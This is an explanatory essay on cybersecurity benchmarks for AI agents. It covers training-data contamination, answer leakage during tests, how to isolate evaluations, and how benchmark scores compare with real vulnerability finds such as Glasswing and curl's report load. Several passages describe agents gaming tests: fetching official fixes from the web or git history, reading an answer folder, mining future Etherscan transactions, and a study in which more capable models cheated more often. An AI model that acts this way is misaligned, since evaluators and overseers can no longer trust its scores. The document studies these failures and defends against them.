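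CyberGym can no longer be used to compare the newest models' results on bugs from before and after their training cutoffs. Its latest bug dates from April 2025, Opus 4.5's cutoff was in May 2025, and the models that passed 80% in 2026 presumably have later cutoffs. The evidence against contamination therefore comes from models that solved at most an eighth of the benchmark in these runs.

### Patches that resemble the official fix

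Shen and colleagues looked for contamination in the patches. One example is a bug in OpenEXR, a library for high-quality image files. Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. Its error message was slightly different, and it added a comment and changed a loop limit. An ordinary text comparison would exaggerate those differences.

The team therefore built a similarity score called DiffBLEU:

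```
DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc)        +  0.3 × BLEU_w(Δr, Δc)
         + 0.2 × Match_ast(Cr, Cc)   +  0.2 × Match_df(Cr, Cc)

Δr, Δc = lines changed by the official patch and by the agent's patch
Cr, Cc = the related code around those changes, in each version
```

Each of the four parts runs from 0 to 1:

- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the short sequences of words and symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the official one.
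- BLEU_w does the same but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, such as `if` and `return`.
- Match_ast compares the structure of the code. It breaks each version into nested pieces, such as a condition inside a loop, and gives the share of the agent's pieces that match the official version.
- Match_df compares how values move through the code. It gives the share of links in the agent's version, for instance from the line that sets a variable to a line that uses it, that also occur in the official version.

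Before comparing the changed lines, the program removes comments and replaces fixed values, such as the text of an error message, with placeholders. It keeps added and removed lines apart, so adding a check doesn't look like deleting the same check.

Shen and colleagues treat a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Identical changed lines add only 0.6 to the score, so the surrounding code must also partly match. In the image library, a patch that added the official length check with a different error message would score close to 1. A patch that ended the loop early in `copy_comment` would score close to 0.

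The team applied this score to patches for the 300 SEC-bench tasks in two settings. In the first, the model worked alone from the sanitizer report and the code that the official patch changes, with the enclosing function, and couldn't explore the project or test its patch. In the second, the same model ran as an agent with the whole project, the commands to build and test it, and the PoC.

| Model | Agent harness | Patches above 0.75, model alone | Patches above 0.75, agent |
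|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Average | | 11% | 25% |

To choose the threshold, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.6, write patches for 100 random ARVO bugs. Three security researchers judged whether each patch was substantially similar to the official one, and the majority decided. The team then tested the threshold on a second set of 100 bugs. People had judged every patch that scored above 0.75 to be similar, but only 1.1% of those that scored below it.

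This is good evidence that the score measures similarity, though only about ten patches (1.1%) scored above the threshold. With ten correct results out of ten, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about a quarter. More importantly, the reviewers judged whether two patches were alike, but nobody could check whether the model had remembered the fix.

### Do the two findings conflict?

The two findings concern different parts of the work. An agent writing a PoC can use a remembered fix to locate the fault, but it still has to build the input. At the standard level, CyberGym's description already gives much of the information about where the fault is. For an agent writing a patch, a remembered fix is the complete answer. Neither team compared older and newer bugs in a test of repair alone, where memory should matter most.

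An agent's patch can also resemble the original fix without the agent remembering it. Most fixes are only a few lines long, and many of those have one natural form. Two engineers working independently would probably both repair the image library by comparing the stated length with the number of bytes available.

The agents matched the official fix more than twice as often as the models working alone, which is harder to explain because the models had been told which code to change. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent sees more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. Testing may also help, since an agent that can compile the project and rerun the PoC can discard attempts that don't work. That alone may bring its final patch closer to the official one.

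Some agents may also have looked up the fix. According to a survey by Le and colleagues, SEC-bench leaves the full version history in the project and lets its containers connect to the internet. Shen and colleagues report that they followed SEC-bench's setup for the repair instructions but don't say whether they removed the history. Part of the 25% could therefore come from leakage, and the run records should show whether it did.

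Models do remember some fixes. OpenAI found that frontier models reproduced fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The 25% is best read as the share of patches that might be copies. Far fewer may actually be copies, but a model could also use a remembered idea in a patch that looks quite different.

Codex's 97.3% on SEC-bench means it passed about 292 of 300 tasks. Even if all 66 similar patches (22%) were copies and passed, Codex would have passed about 226 of the other 234 tasks, or 96.6%, so memory would explain little of its score. The PoC-only check inflates the score much more.

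Le and colleagues also argue that a model that had simply recalled the official fix should pass the developer's test. In their results, a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed that test. This rules out exact recall for most of those failures, but it doesn't show whether the patches that passed were recalled.

A direct test would have agents repair bugs from before and after the cutoff, with the history removed and the network closed, and compare the DiffBLEU scores of their patches. If a quarter of the patches for bugs after the cutoff also scored above 0.75, natural similarity would explain the result. If hardly any did, memory would be the likelier cause.

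### Moving old bugs into newer code

PatchBench tries to make the remembered patch useless while keeping the bug. DARPA got new bugs by paying experts to write them, but Shen and colleagues start from old ones in ARVO and change the code around them:

1. They reverse the official patch, which gives a set of edits that puts the bug back.
2. They search the project's later history for the newest version that accepts these edits. The project must still compile, the PoC must cause the same sanitizer error, and the official patch must stop it.
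3. They rewrite the code that the official patch changes, along with the function or structure around it. One tool renames variables, restructures loops, swaps blocks and operands, and inserts distracting code. Another makes one larger change for each edited place, such as moving a condition into a new function.
4. They repair by hand anything the rewriting broke, and write a reference patch that fits the new code.

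The search in step 2 allows for some changes in the project. The program looks for the lines that surrounded each edit, and if it can't find a unique match, it tries again with fewer surrounding lines. If the edits don't fit any newer version, the team drops the bug.

The image library's `read_header` might look like this afterwards:

```
take_size(file):
    return first byte of file

read_header(file):
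    image.span = take_size(file)
    image.text = all the remaining bytes
    return image
```

The check is still missing, but the old fix refers to `image.length`, which no longer exists. An agent that pasted that fix in from memory would get a compiler error.

On PatchBench, 0.0% of patches from Codex scored above 0.75, compared with 1.4% from Claude Code and 0.9% from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. About 40% of the patches scored exactly 0, which Shen and colleagues interpret to mean that they changed entirely different places from the reference patch.

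The rewriting may explain only part of this drop. PatchBench's bugs all have official fixes outside the crash stack, so a patch at the point of the crash would differ from the official fix even in the original code. SEC-bench contains 92 such bugs in their original form, and scoring their patches separately would show how much of the drop comes from selecting such bugs.

The results also suggest that correct fixes for the same bug can take different forms. Codex's patches passed every PatchBench check on 126 tasks, and none of them scored above 0.75. Shi and colleagues also found that many successful patches on CyberGym-E2E address the same root cause as the official fix but in a different place. However, PatchBench's bugs are harder to trace than most, and there may be fewer ways to fix a bug caused by a missing check at the point of the crash.

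Rewriting the code mainly prevents literal copying. A model that can recall that mruby's compiler once packed its arguments wrongly can still use that to decide where to look, even if the variables are renamed. The rewritten code may also be harder to read than code developers would write, so the rewriting itself could cause part of an agent's difficulty.

PatchBench is now also public, so future models may train on it. Shen and colleagues propose repeating the procedure on newly discovered bugs. That would take much less work than writing new bugs by hand, although people would still have to check every reference patch.

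### Looking up the answer during the test

In the Northwestern study, Le and colleagues found the clearest evidence of leakage by running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in deliberately imperfect setups and reading the records.

In one case, Claude Code had its web tools on, as it does by default. The task was to fix a bug in xz, a Go package for compressed files, that let the function `ReadUvarint` read input without limit. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests about the function, and the last one retrieved the official fix. The agent's patch passed both the PoC check and the developer's test, and its final message cited the official fix's URL.

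Another setup kept the project's version history. The bug was in bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent read in the bug description that an earlier problem, issue 56, had returned. It searched the history for that number, found the earlier repair and followed it almost line by line, as a human developer would have done. Deleting only the commits made after the buggy version would not have prevented this, because the repair was older than that version.

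In an early version of their own test system, the researchers gave the agent full administrator rights in its container. A folder there held the build scripts, which the agent needed, along with the official patch and the developer's test. On a PHP bug, the agent's first six actions all involved this folder. It opened a settings file that gave the location of the official patch, and its edits were identical to that patch.

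Le and colleagues estimate that wrong permissions affected about 5% of cases in a complete run, but they give no separate figures for the web and the version history. Leakage can have a much larger effect when the answer is easy to find, as a test of attacks on smart contracts showed.

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a test that Park and Gleason ran for the investment firm a16z. They collected 20 past attacks on Ethereum in which the attacker had manipulated a price that a contract relied on. Codex with GPT-5.4 got the address of each contract, the point in time to attack and a private copy of the blockchain, and had to write an attack that made more than $100. The researchers told it to look for price manipulation but did not explain the flaw.

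The agent succeeded on 10 of the 20. It had access to Etherscan, a service that publishes Ethereum's records, so that it could read the contracts' source code. It also used Etherscan to list transactions from after the chosen point, found the real attack among them and modeled its own attack on it.

Park and Gleason then limited Etherscan to source code and descriptions of the contracts' functions, froze the copy of the blockchain at the chosen point and blocked the rest of the network. The agent succeeded on 2 of the 20. A drop this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, and the records of the first run show the cause. The lower score also fits better with the results of Peng and colleagues, whose agents failed to profit from any of 22 recent attacks.

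Other searches have found much less of this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI models to read the records of its past tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. Hamin and Edelman put this at 0.3% of Cybench runs in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% of runs succeeded because the agent had looked up or installed a newer version of the code.

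CAISI calls this "solution contamination", although the answer comes from the test environment, not from training. Hamin and Edelman treat the rates as lower bounds, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The rates probably don't generalize well to other benchmarks, because they depend heavily on how easily an agent can reach the answer. In a16z's test, the agent could get it with one request to a service it already had to use.

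Newer models may also be more likely to find it. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, cites an experiment in which Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic researchers rewrote common benchmarks so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

### Keeping the answer out of reach

The most reliable way to stop an agent from reading the answer file is to keep the file out of the agent's container. Le and colleagues now copy only the files the agent may see into a separate folder and run the agent without administrator rights. They keep the official patch and the developer's test in storage that only the evaluator's container can open.

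After downloading the vulnerable version, they also delete the project's history and replace it with a single commit that contains the buggy code. In their survey, SEC-bench, ARVO and four other benchmarks kept the full history. PatchAgent, another repair benchmark, deleted the history from the copy that it patches but left it in the copy that the agent reads.

Switching off an agent's web tools doesn't cut off its network access, because an agent with a command line can still download a page or fetch the project's newer commits. None of the surveyed benchmarks blocked such connections at the network level. CyberGym-E2E's prompt forbids network access and warns that using it will invalidate the solution, but the rule works only if the agent obeys it or somebody checks. 1Password's researchers checked and excluded 400 patches.

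CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes running coding tests fully offline but, as a compromise, letting agents in cybersecurity tests install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. This access is more realistic, since a human researcher would install tools and read documentation. But in a repair test, an agent could get the answer by installing the newest package of the vulnerable library, which usually contains the fix. A local copy of the package collection, frozen at a date before the fix, would prevent this.

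Whether to allow web search also depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who targets a known bug can search the web, so a test of the danger from known bugs might reasonably allow it. But the result would then be weak evidence of whether the agent can find or repair a bug that nobody has described.

Tight isolation also protects outside organisations. Agents under test have reached such organisations' real systems, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, and Digital Trends, *Once again, OpenAI and Anthropic AI models are going rogue*.

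Evaluators also need precise rules about what agents may look up. An earlier CAISI prompt for a test of known web vulnerabilities banned agents from using any information beyond what they were given, although CAISI considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. The new version allows that but bans looking up attack code or published analyses of the flaw. If the rules are unclear, a cautious model could score lower than an equally skilled one that ignored them.

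Publishing run records lets other people find leaks that the organisers missed. When SWE-bench users discovered that agents were reading future fixes in the version history, they could measure the effect from the leaderboard's public records. Reading thousands of long records by hand is impractical, so CAISI uses several AI reviewers and has people check what they flag. The AI reviewers were more reliable when they had the intended solution to compare with. But solutions published in a convenient form may end up in the next models' training data, so CAISI suggests sharing them only on request.

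Sometimes the leak comes from the people who submit the agent. Terminal-Bench removed one company's agent from its leaderboard because the program contained encrypted solutions, and the company apologised. Terminal-Bench removed another company's agent because the submission included each task's test files, which that company called an accident. A third agent had downloaded solutions from the internet and added them to its own instructions, and the organisers changed its scores on those tasks to zero. They now require the full record of every successful run and use an AI judge to look for solutions that the agent found online.

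## Do benchmark scores predict success at finding new vulnerabilities?

Searching for undiscovered vulnerabilities avoids both contamination and leakage. Wang and colleagues ran such a search with two models they had also scored on CyberGym, which is the most direct test of whether the score predicts performance outside the benchmark.

### Two models on 431 projects

The researchers gave OpenHands the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which have a total of 1,748 fuzz targets. The agent got no description of a flaw, as in level 0 of CyberGym. The researchers then examined the resulting crashes by hand and counted the distinct zero-days.

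| Model | CyberGym score, level 1 | Crashes | Confirmed zero-days | Zero-days per 100 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 16 | 7 | 44 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% (300 tasks) | 56 | 22 | 39 |

GPT-5 scored 2.3 times as high as GPT-4.1 on the benchmark and found 3.1 times as many zero-days. Both models found the same four zero-days, GPT-5 alone found another 18, and GPT-4.1 alone found another 3. If the models were equally good at this search, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur about once in 700 trials, so GPT-5 was almost certainly better at it.

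About 40% of crashes became zero-days for both. The other 60% were not necessarily harmless, because several crashes can share one root cause and the researchers counted each vulnerability once.

Wang and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are too few to show this, because the higher-scoring one would find more new bugs half the time even if benchmark scores were unrelated to the ability to find them. The search also closely resembled the benchmark, with the same kind of project, the same sanitizers and ready-made fuzz targets, so it can't show whether scores predict success on web applications.

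The researchers confirmed the findings themselves and reported 34 zero-days to maintainers, including nine that agents had triggered by accident during the benchmark runs. Maintainers had patched 10 of the 34 by the time of the paper. The nine found by accident had been in the code for at least 969 days on average, even though OSS-Fuzz tests these projects continuously.

### Project Glasswing and its dashboard

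In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical. Most were still secret, so outsiders couldn't check them.

Mozilla's results are easier to assess because the people who had to repair the code also counted the vulnerabilities. The company fixed 271 that it had found in Firefox 150 while testing the model. *Mythos har hittat defekt i Curl*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, lists 180 of them as severe, 80 as moderate and 11 as minor.

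Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and tracks the results on a public dashboard. The table combines its May figures, some taken from a mailing-list message on Openwall (2026), with the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by hand | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid, of those reviewed | 90.6% | 94.2% |
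| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Six security firms hired by Anthropic do nearly all the reviewing. They reproduce each bug, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainer. The 94.2% rate comes from their reviews and covers only the findings they have reviewed so far, starting with the apparently serious ones. The rate for the other 31,590 candidates could be lower.

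"Valid" also includes bugs that somebody else had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker can't normally reach the code. The firms didn't check the approximately 63% of Anthropic's reports that went straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "acknowledged", a label on 3,635 findings in November, means only that the maintainer replied.

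Patches are the best evidence on the dashboard that maintainers agreed with a finding, though they arrive late. In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers normally have 90 days, some fix bugs without announcing it, and many are overloaded, with some asking the company to slow down. The 90-day window now explains much less of the shortfall. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, about 60% of those findings would have had no known patch more than five months later.

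Commercial software gets patched faster. Anthropic says customers of its code-scanning product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

Two outside critics have questioned the open-source figures. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, objects that readers have to trust Anthropic because it withholds the details. Anthropic does publish a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed, but this can't show that the bug was real.

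*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with the ledger of individual findings about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed only 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the claimed share of valid findings.

The withdrawn entries are weak evidence for that doubt, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description and issues a new hash. The mismatch between 421 and 202 is harder to dismiss. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the figures come from Anthropic's site.

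### What arrived at curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, has published more about these reports than most maintainers. On 5 November 2026, curl received an email from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service modelled on OSS-Fuzz, announcing 45 vulnerabilities. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team spent days on them and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
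| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Backwards: the suggested change would have created the vulnerability | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real fault, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but only 5 (11%) described a vulnerability. The scanner's accuracy therefore depends on whether it is measured by real faults or by vulnerabilities.

The 11% is partly due to a recent change in curl's rules. The project has raised the bar for low-severity vulnerabilities and now files more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. Still, ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year.

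The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell and then recovered. *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*, from the Czech technology site Root.cz, puts it above 15% until about 2024 and below 5% in 2025, when many reports described functions or crashes that didn't exist. In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, and none was a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. By April, the confirmed share was 15–16%, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*.

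By then curl was receiving about one report a day, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025. In late October, it received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The security team then decided to handle all low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help.

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that made-up reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, and that every report from the last few months involved AI to some extent. These reports usually include a working proof of concept, which used to be the hard part of reporting a bug. But the models are still poor at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is, a weakness Stenberg also sees in human reporters.

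### The work that a score leaves out

A benchmark such as CyberGym charges nothing for a wrong answer, but a maintainer has to read every report, including the wrong ones. The cost of a real find therefore depends on how many others come with it:

```
checking hours per vulnerability = hours to check one report / share confirmed
```

Stenberg (2026) reports in a set of October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that checking each report takes between hours and days, and that better reports take longer. If the average is four hours, each confirmed vulnerability requires about 36 hours of checking when 11% of reports are confirmed, and eight hours when 50% are. Two agents that find the same bugs would therefore have equal CyberGym scores, but one could create four or more times as much checking work.

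Some of the work comes from bugs that an attacker can't use. In May 2026 somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for Stenberg and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and filed another as an ordinary bug. The other three described limits that curl's documentation already states, according to @IT's Japanese news report *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

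A programmer who uses a library has to respect such limits, but a fuzz target might not. Suppose the manual for the invented image library requires programs to call `read_header` before `copy_comment`. A fuzz target that calls them in the wrong order could crash, and a sanitizer would report a memory error, but no correctly written program would have the problem.

Claude's severity ratings also tend to be too high. Garrity found that, among the Glasswing findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In the May review, the security firms confirmed a high or critical rating for 62.4% of the findings the model had rated that way. Inflated ratings also waste time, because maintainers interrupt other work for critical bugs.

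Duplicates barely matter in a benchmark, where every agent is supposed to find the same known bug, but a second report of a real-world flaw has almost no value. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that maintainers now see the same flaw several days in a row. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the load balancer HAProxy, has started to abandon the usual secrecy period because anyone with a common tool could find the bug again the next day. Garrity found 18 Glasswing bugs that were already patched before Anthropic reported them. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

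A patch also has to suit the maintainer. Many of the OSS-Scanner reports included one, and Stenberg says a few were almost exactly what curl needed. More often, a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. On 18 November, 11 of the reported bugs were still open. Stenberg says most were theoretical problems that no user had run into, and that curl may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial.

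OpenAI says that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl, Go and Python, have joined the open-source branch of its security programme, Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, frontier models produce many false positives, so engineers from Trail of Bits review every issue before a maintainer sees it. They reproduce the bug, compare it with the project's documentation, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write a patch in the style the maintainers prefer. A CyberGym task involves only the first step, reproducing the bug.

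### Benchmarks for other kinds of software

Several newer benchmarks cover flaws that crashes don't reveal. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 184 high-severity security advisories, published between November 2025 and April 2026, from 23 popular projects. One example is a flaw in Open WebUI, an interface for chatting with AI models, where text from a saved prompt could pass through several components and run as code in another user's browser.

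The agent may search and read the code but can't run it. Its answer has to contain three parts:

- the entry point, where outside input reaches the program;
- the critical operation, where the harm happens or where a check is missing;
- the trace, which is the list of steps that connects them.

A location counts as correct if it is in the right file and within five lines of the one reviewers marked. The benchmark counts an advisory as found if at least one of the agent's answers gets both the entry point and the critical operation right.

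On the 31 advisories with the longest traces, the best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenHands, found 7 (22.6%). The same model found 3 in Claude Code. Both numbers are imprecise because there were so few tasks. Ji and colleagues call this end-to-end detection, but the agent receives the advisory's title and description, so the task is closer to CyberGym's level 1 than to a search for unknown flaws. The test also did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

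VulnGym roughly measures false alarms. In a separate test, the agent received the correct entry point and had to name the critical operations reachable from it. At best, 5.2% of the places it named matched a marked one. Some of the others could be real flaws that the advisory doesn't mention, but a reviewer would still have to check about 19 places for every match.

Another way to measure false alarms is to test the agent on patched code. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) has the agent name the vulnerable files in a whole project without hints about their location, and also runs it on the patched version. An agent that names the same file both times has probably reacted to code that looks risky and missed the actual flaw.

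CWE-bench, from November 2026, tests agents on defence. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues planted vulnerabilities of 185 types in projects written in eight languages. The agent has an hour, without internet access, to find and repair every important vulnerability. An automatic check then runs attacks against the patched project and tests its normal functions. The researchers keep 150 of the 250 tasks private, and the check rejects the published fix for the original bug, so an agent can't pass by remembering that fix.

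Claude Opus 5.5 repaired the project in 67.1% of attempts, just ahead of Muse Wonder (66.1%), Gemini 4 Argon (65.0%) and GPT-6 Astra (64.2%). With four attempts per task, Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once on 79.2% of tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired the project in 57.6% of attempts and cost $0.04 per attempt, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any of the eleven agents.

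These are high scores for agents that didn't know what kind of flaw to look for. But every task contains a vulnerability, and the instructions ask for an audit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can correctly conclude that a project has no vulnerabilities. Unnecessary changes don't lower the score unless they break a function that the tests cover.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also found that the best agent varies by class of weakness, and concluded that a narrow benchmark can rank agents differently from a broad one. Their data only weakly support this for the leading agents. Each of the ten classes has 17 to 40 tasks, so the margin of error within a class is more than ten points. The four leading agents are within three points of each other, so their order would change between classes by chance.

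The differences between classes are more informative. The best agent scored 79.5% on cryptography and secrets but 59.8% on logins and sessions. By language, the best score was 75.0% in C and C++, 69.0% in Go, 65.3% in JavaScript and TypeScript, 62.5% in Java and 58.6% in Python.

ZeroDayBench has a similar aim on a smaller scale. According to the comparison by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, it has 22 tasks across six languages, with vulnerabilities planted in real projects. The agent can receive any of five levels of information, so the benchmark can separate how hard a flaw is to find from how hard it is to fix. With only 22 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

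### Have rising scores meant more finds?

There is a reasonable case that benchmark scores have predicted success at finding new vulnerabilities. CyberGym's best single-model score more than quadrupled between June 2025 and April 2026, and over roughly the same period the reports sent to curl went from often invented to mostly accurate. Curl's decision to stop paying for reports probably removed some of the worst ones, but Stenberg gives better tools as the main reason, and maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they see the same trend. Epoch AI also found a spike in 2026 in severe vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations, though that count includes bugs found without AI.

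Anthropic says that Mozilla found more than ten times as many Firefox vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved about ten times as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6. The two ratios are probably close by coincidence, because ExploitGym tests attacks on known bugs and Mozilla may have searched much harder with Mythos Preview. But both suggest a large improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

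However, the same model can perform very differently on different software. Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl. Firefox is much larger, and curl's developers had already used other AI tools to fix 200 to 300 bugs in the preceding months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, and told Elektroniktidningen that people would now run more AI on curl to prove him wrong. A later curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, which SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. So the scan had left many bugs in curl unfound. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on the model, how often people search, and what earlier searches missed.

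Scores on memory errors may also be a poor guide to success with other flaws. Agents mostly failed on AnonVul's broken access rules, and they did better on C and C++ than on the other languages in CWE-bench. CyberGym tests memory errors from heavily fuzzed projects, but the real campaigns found a wider range of flaws. Of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic had published by 2 November, about 70% concern memory errors. The rest include flaws that allow a login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat, a database attack on the publishing system Ghost and forged certificates in the cryptography library wolfSSL. A model with a high CyberGym score found flaws of a kind that CyberGym doesn't test, but its score could not have predicted how many.

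The fairest comparison would give several models the same budget on the same current software and let the maintainers judge the reports. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an internal test that meets part of this standard. The model receives the current release of an open-source project, looks for an unknown vulnerability with the greatest possible impact and writes a report. OpenAI scores both the severity of the vulnerability and the accuracy of the report's severity rating, so an exaggerated report loses points.
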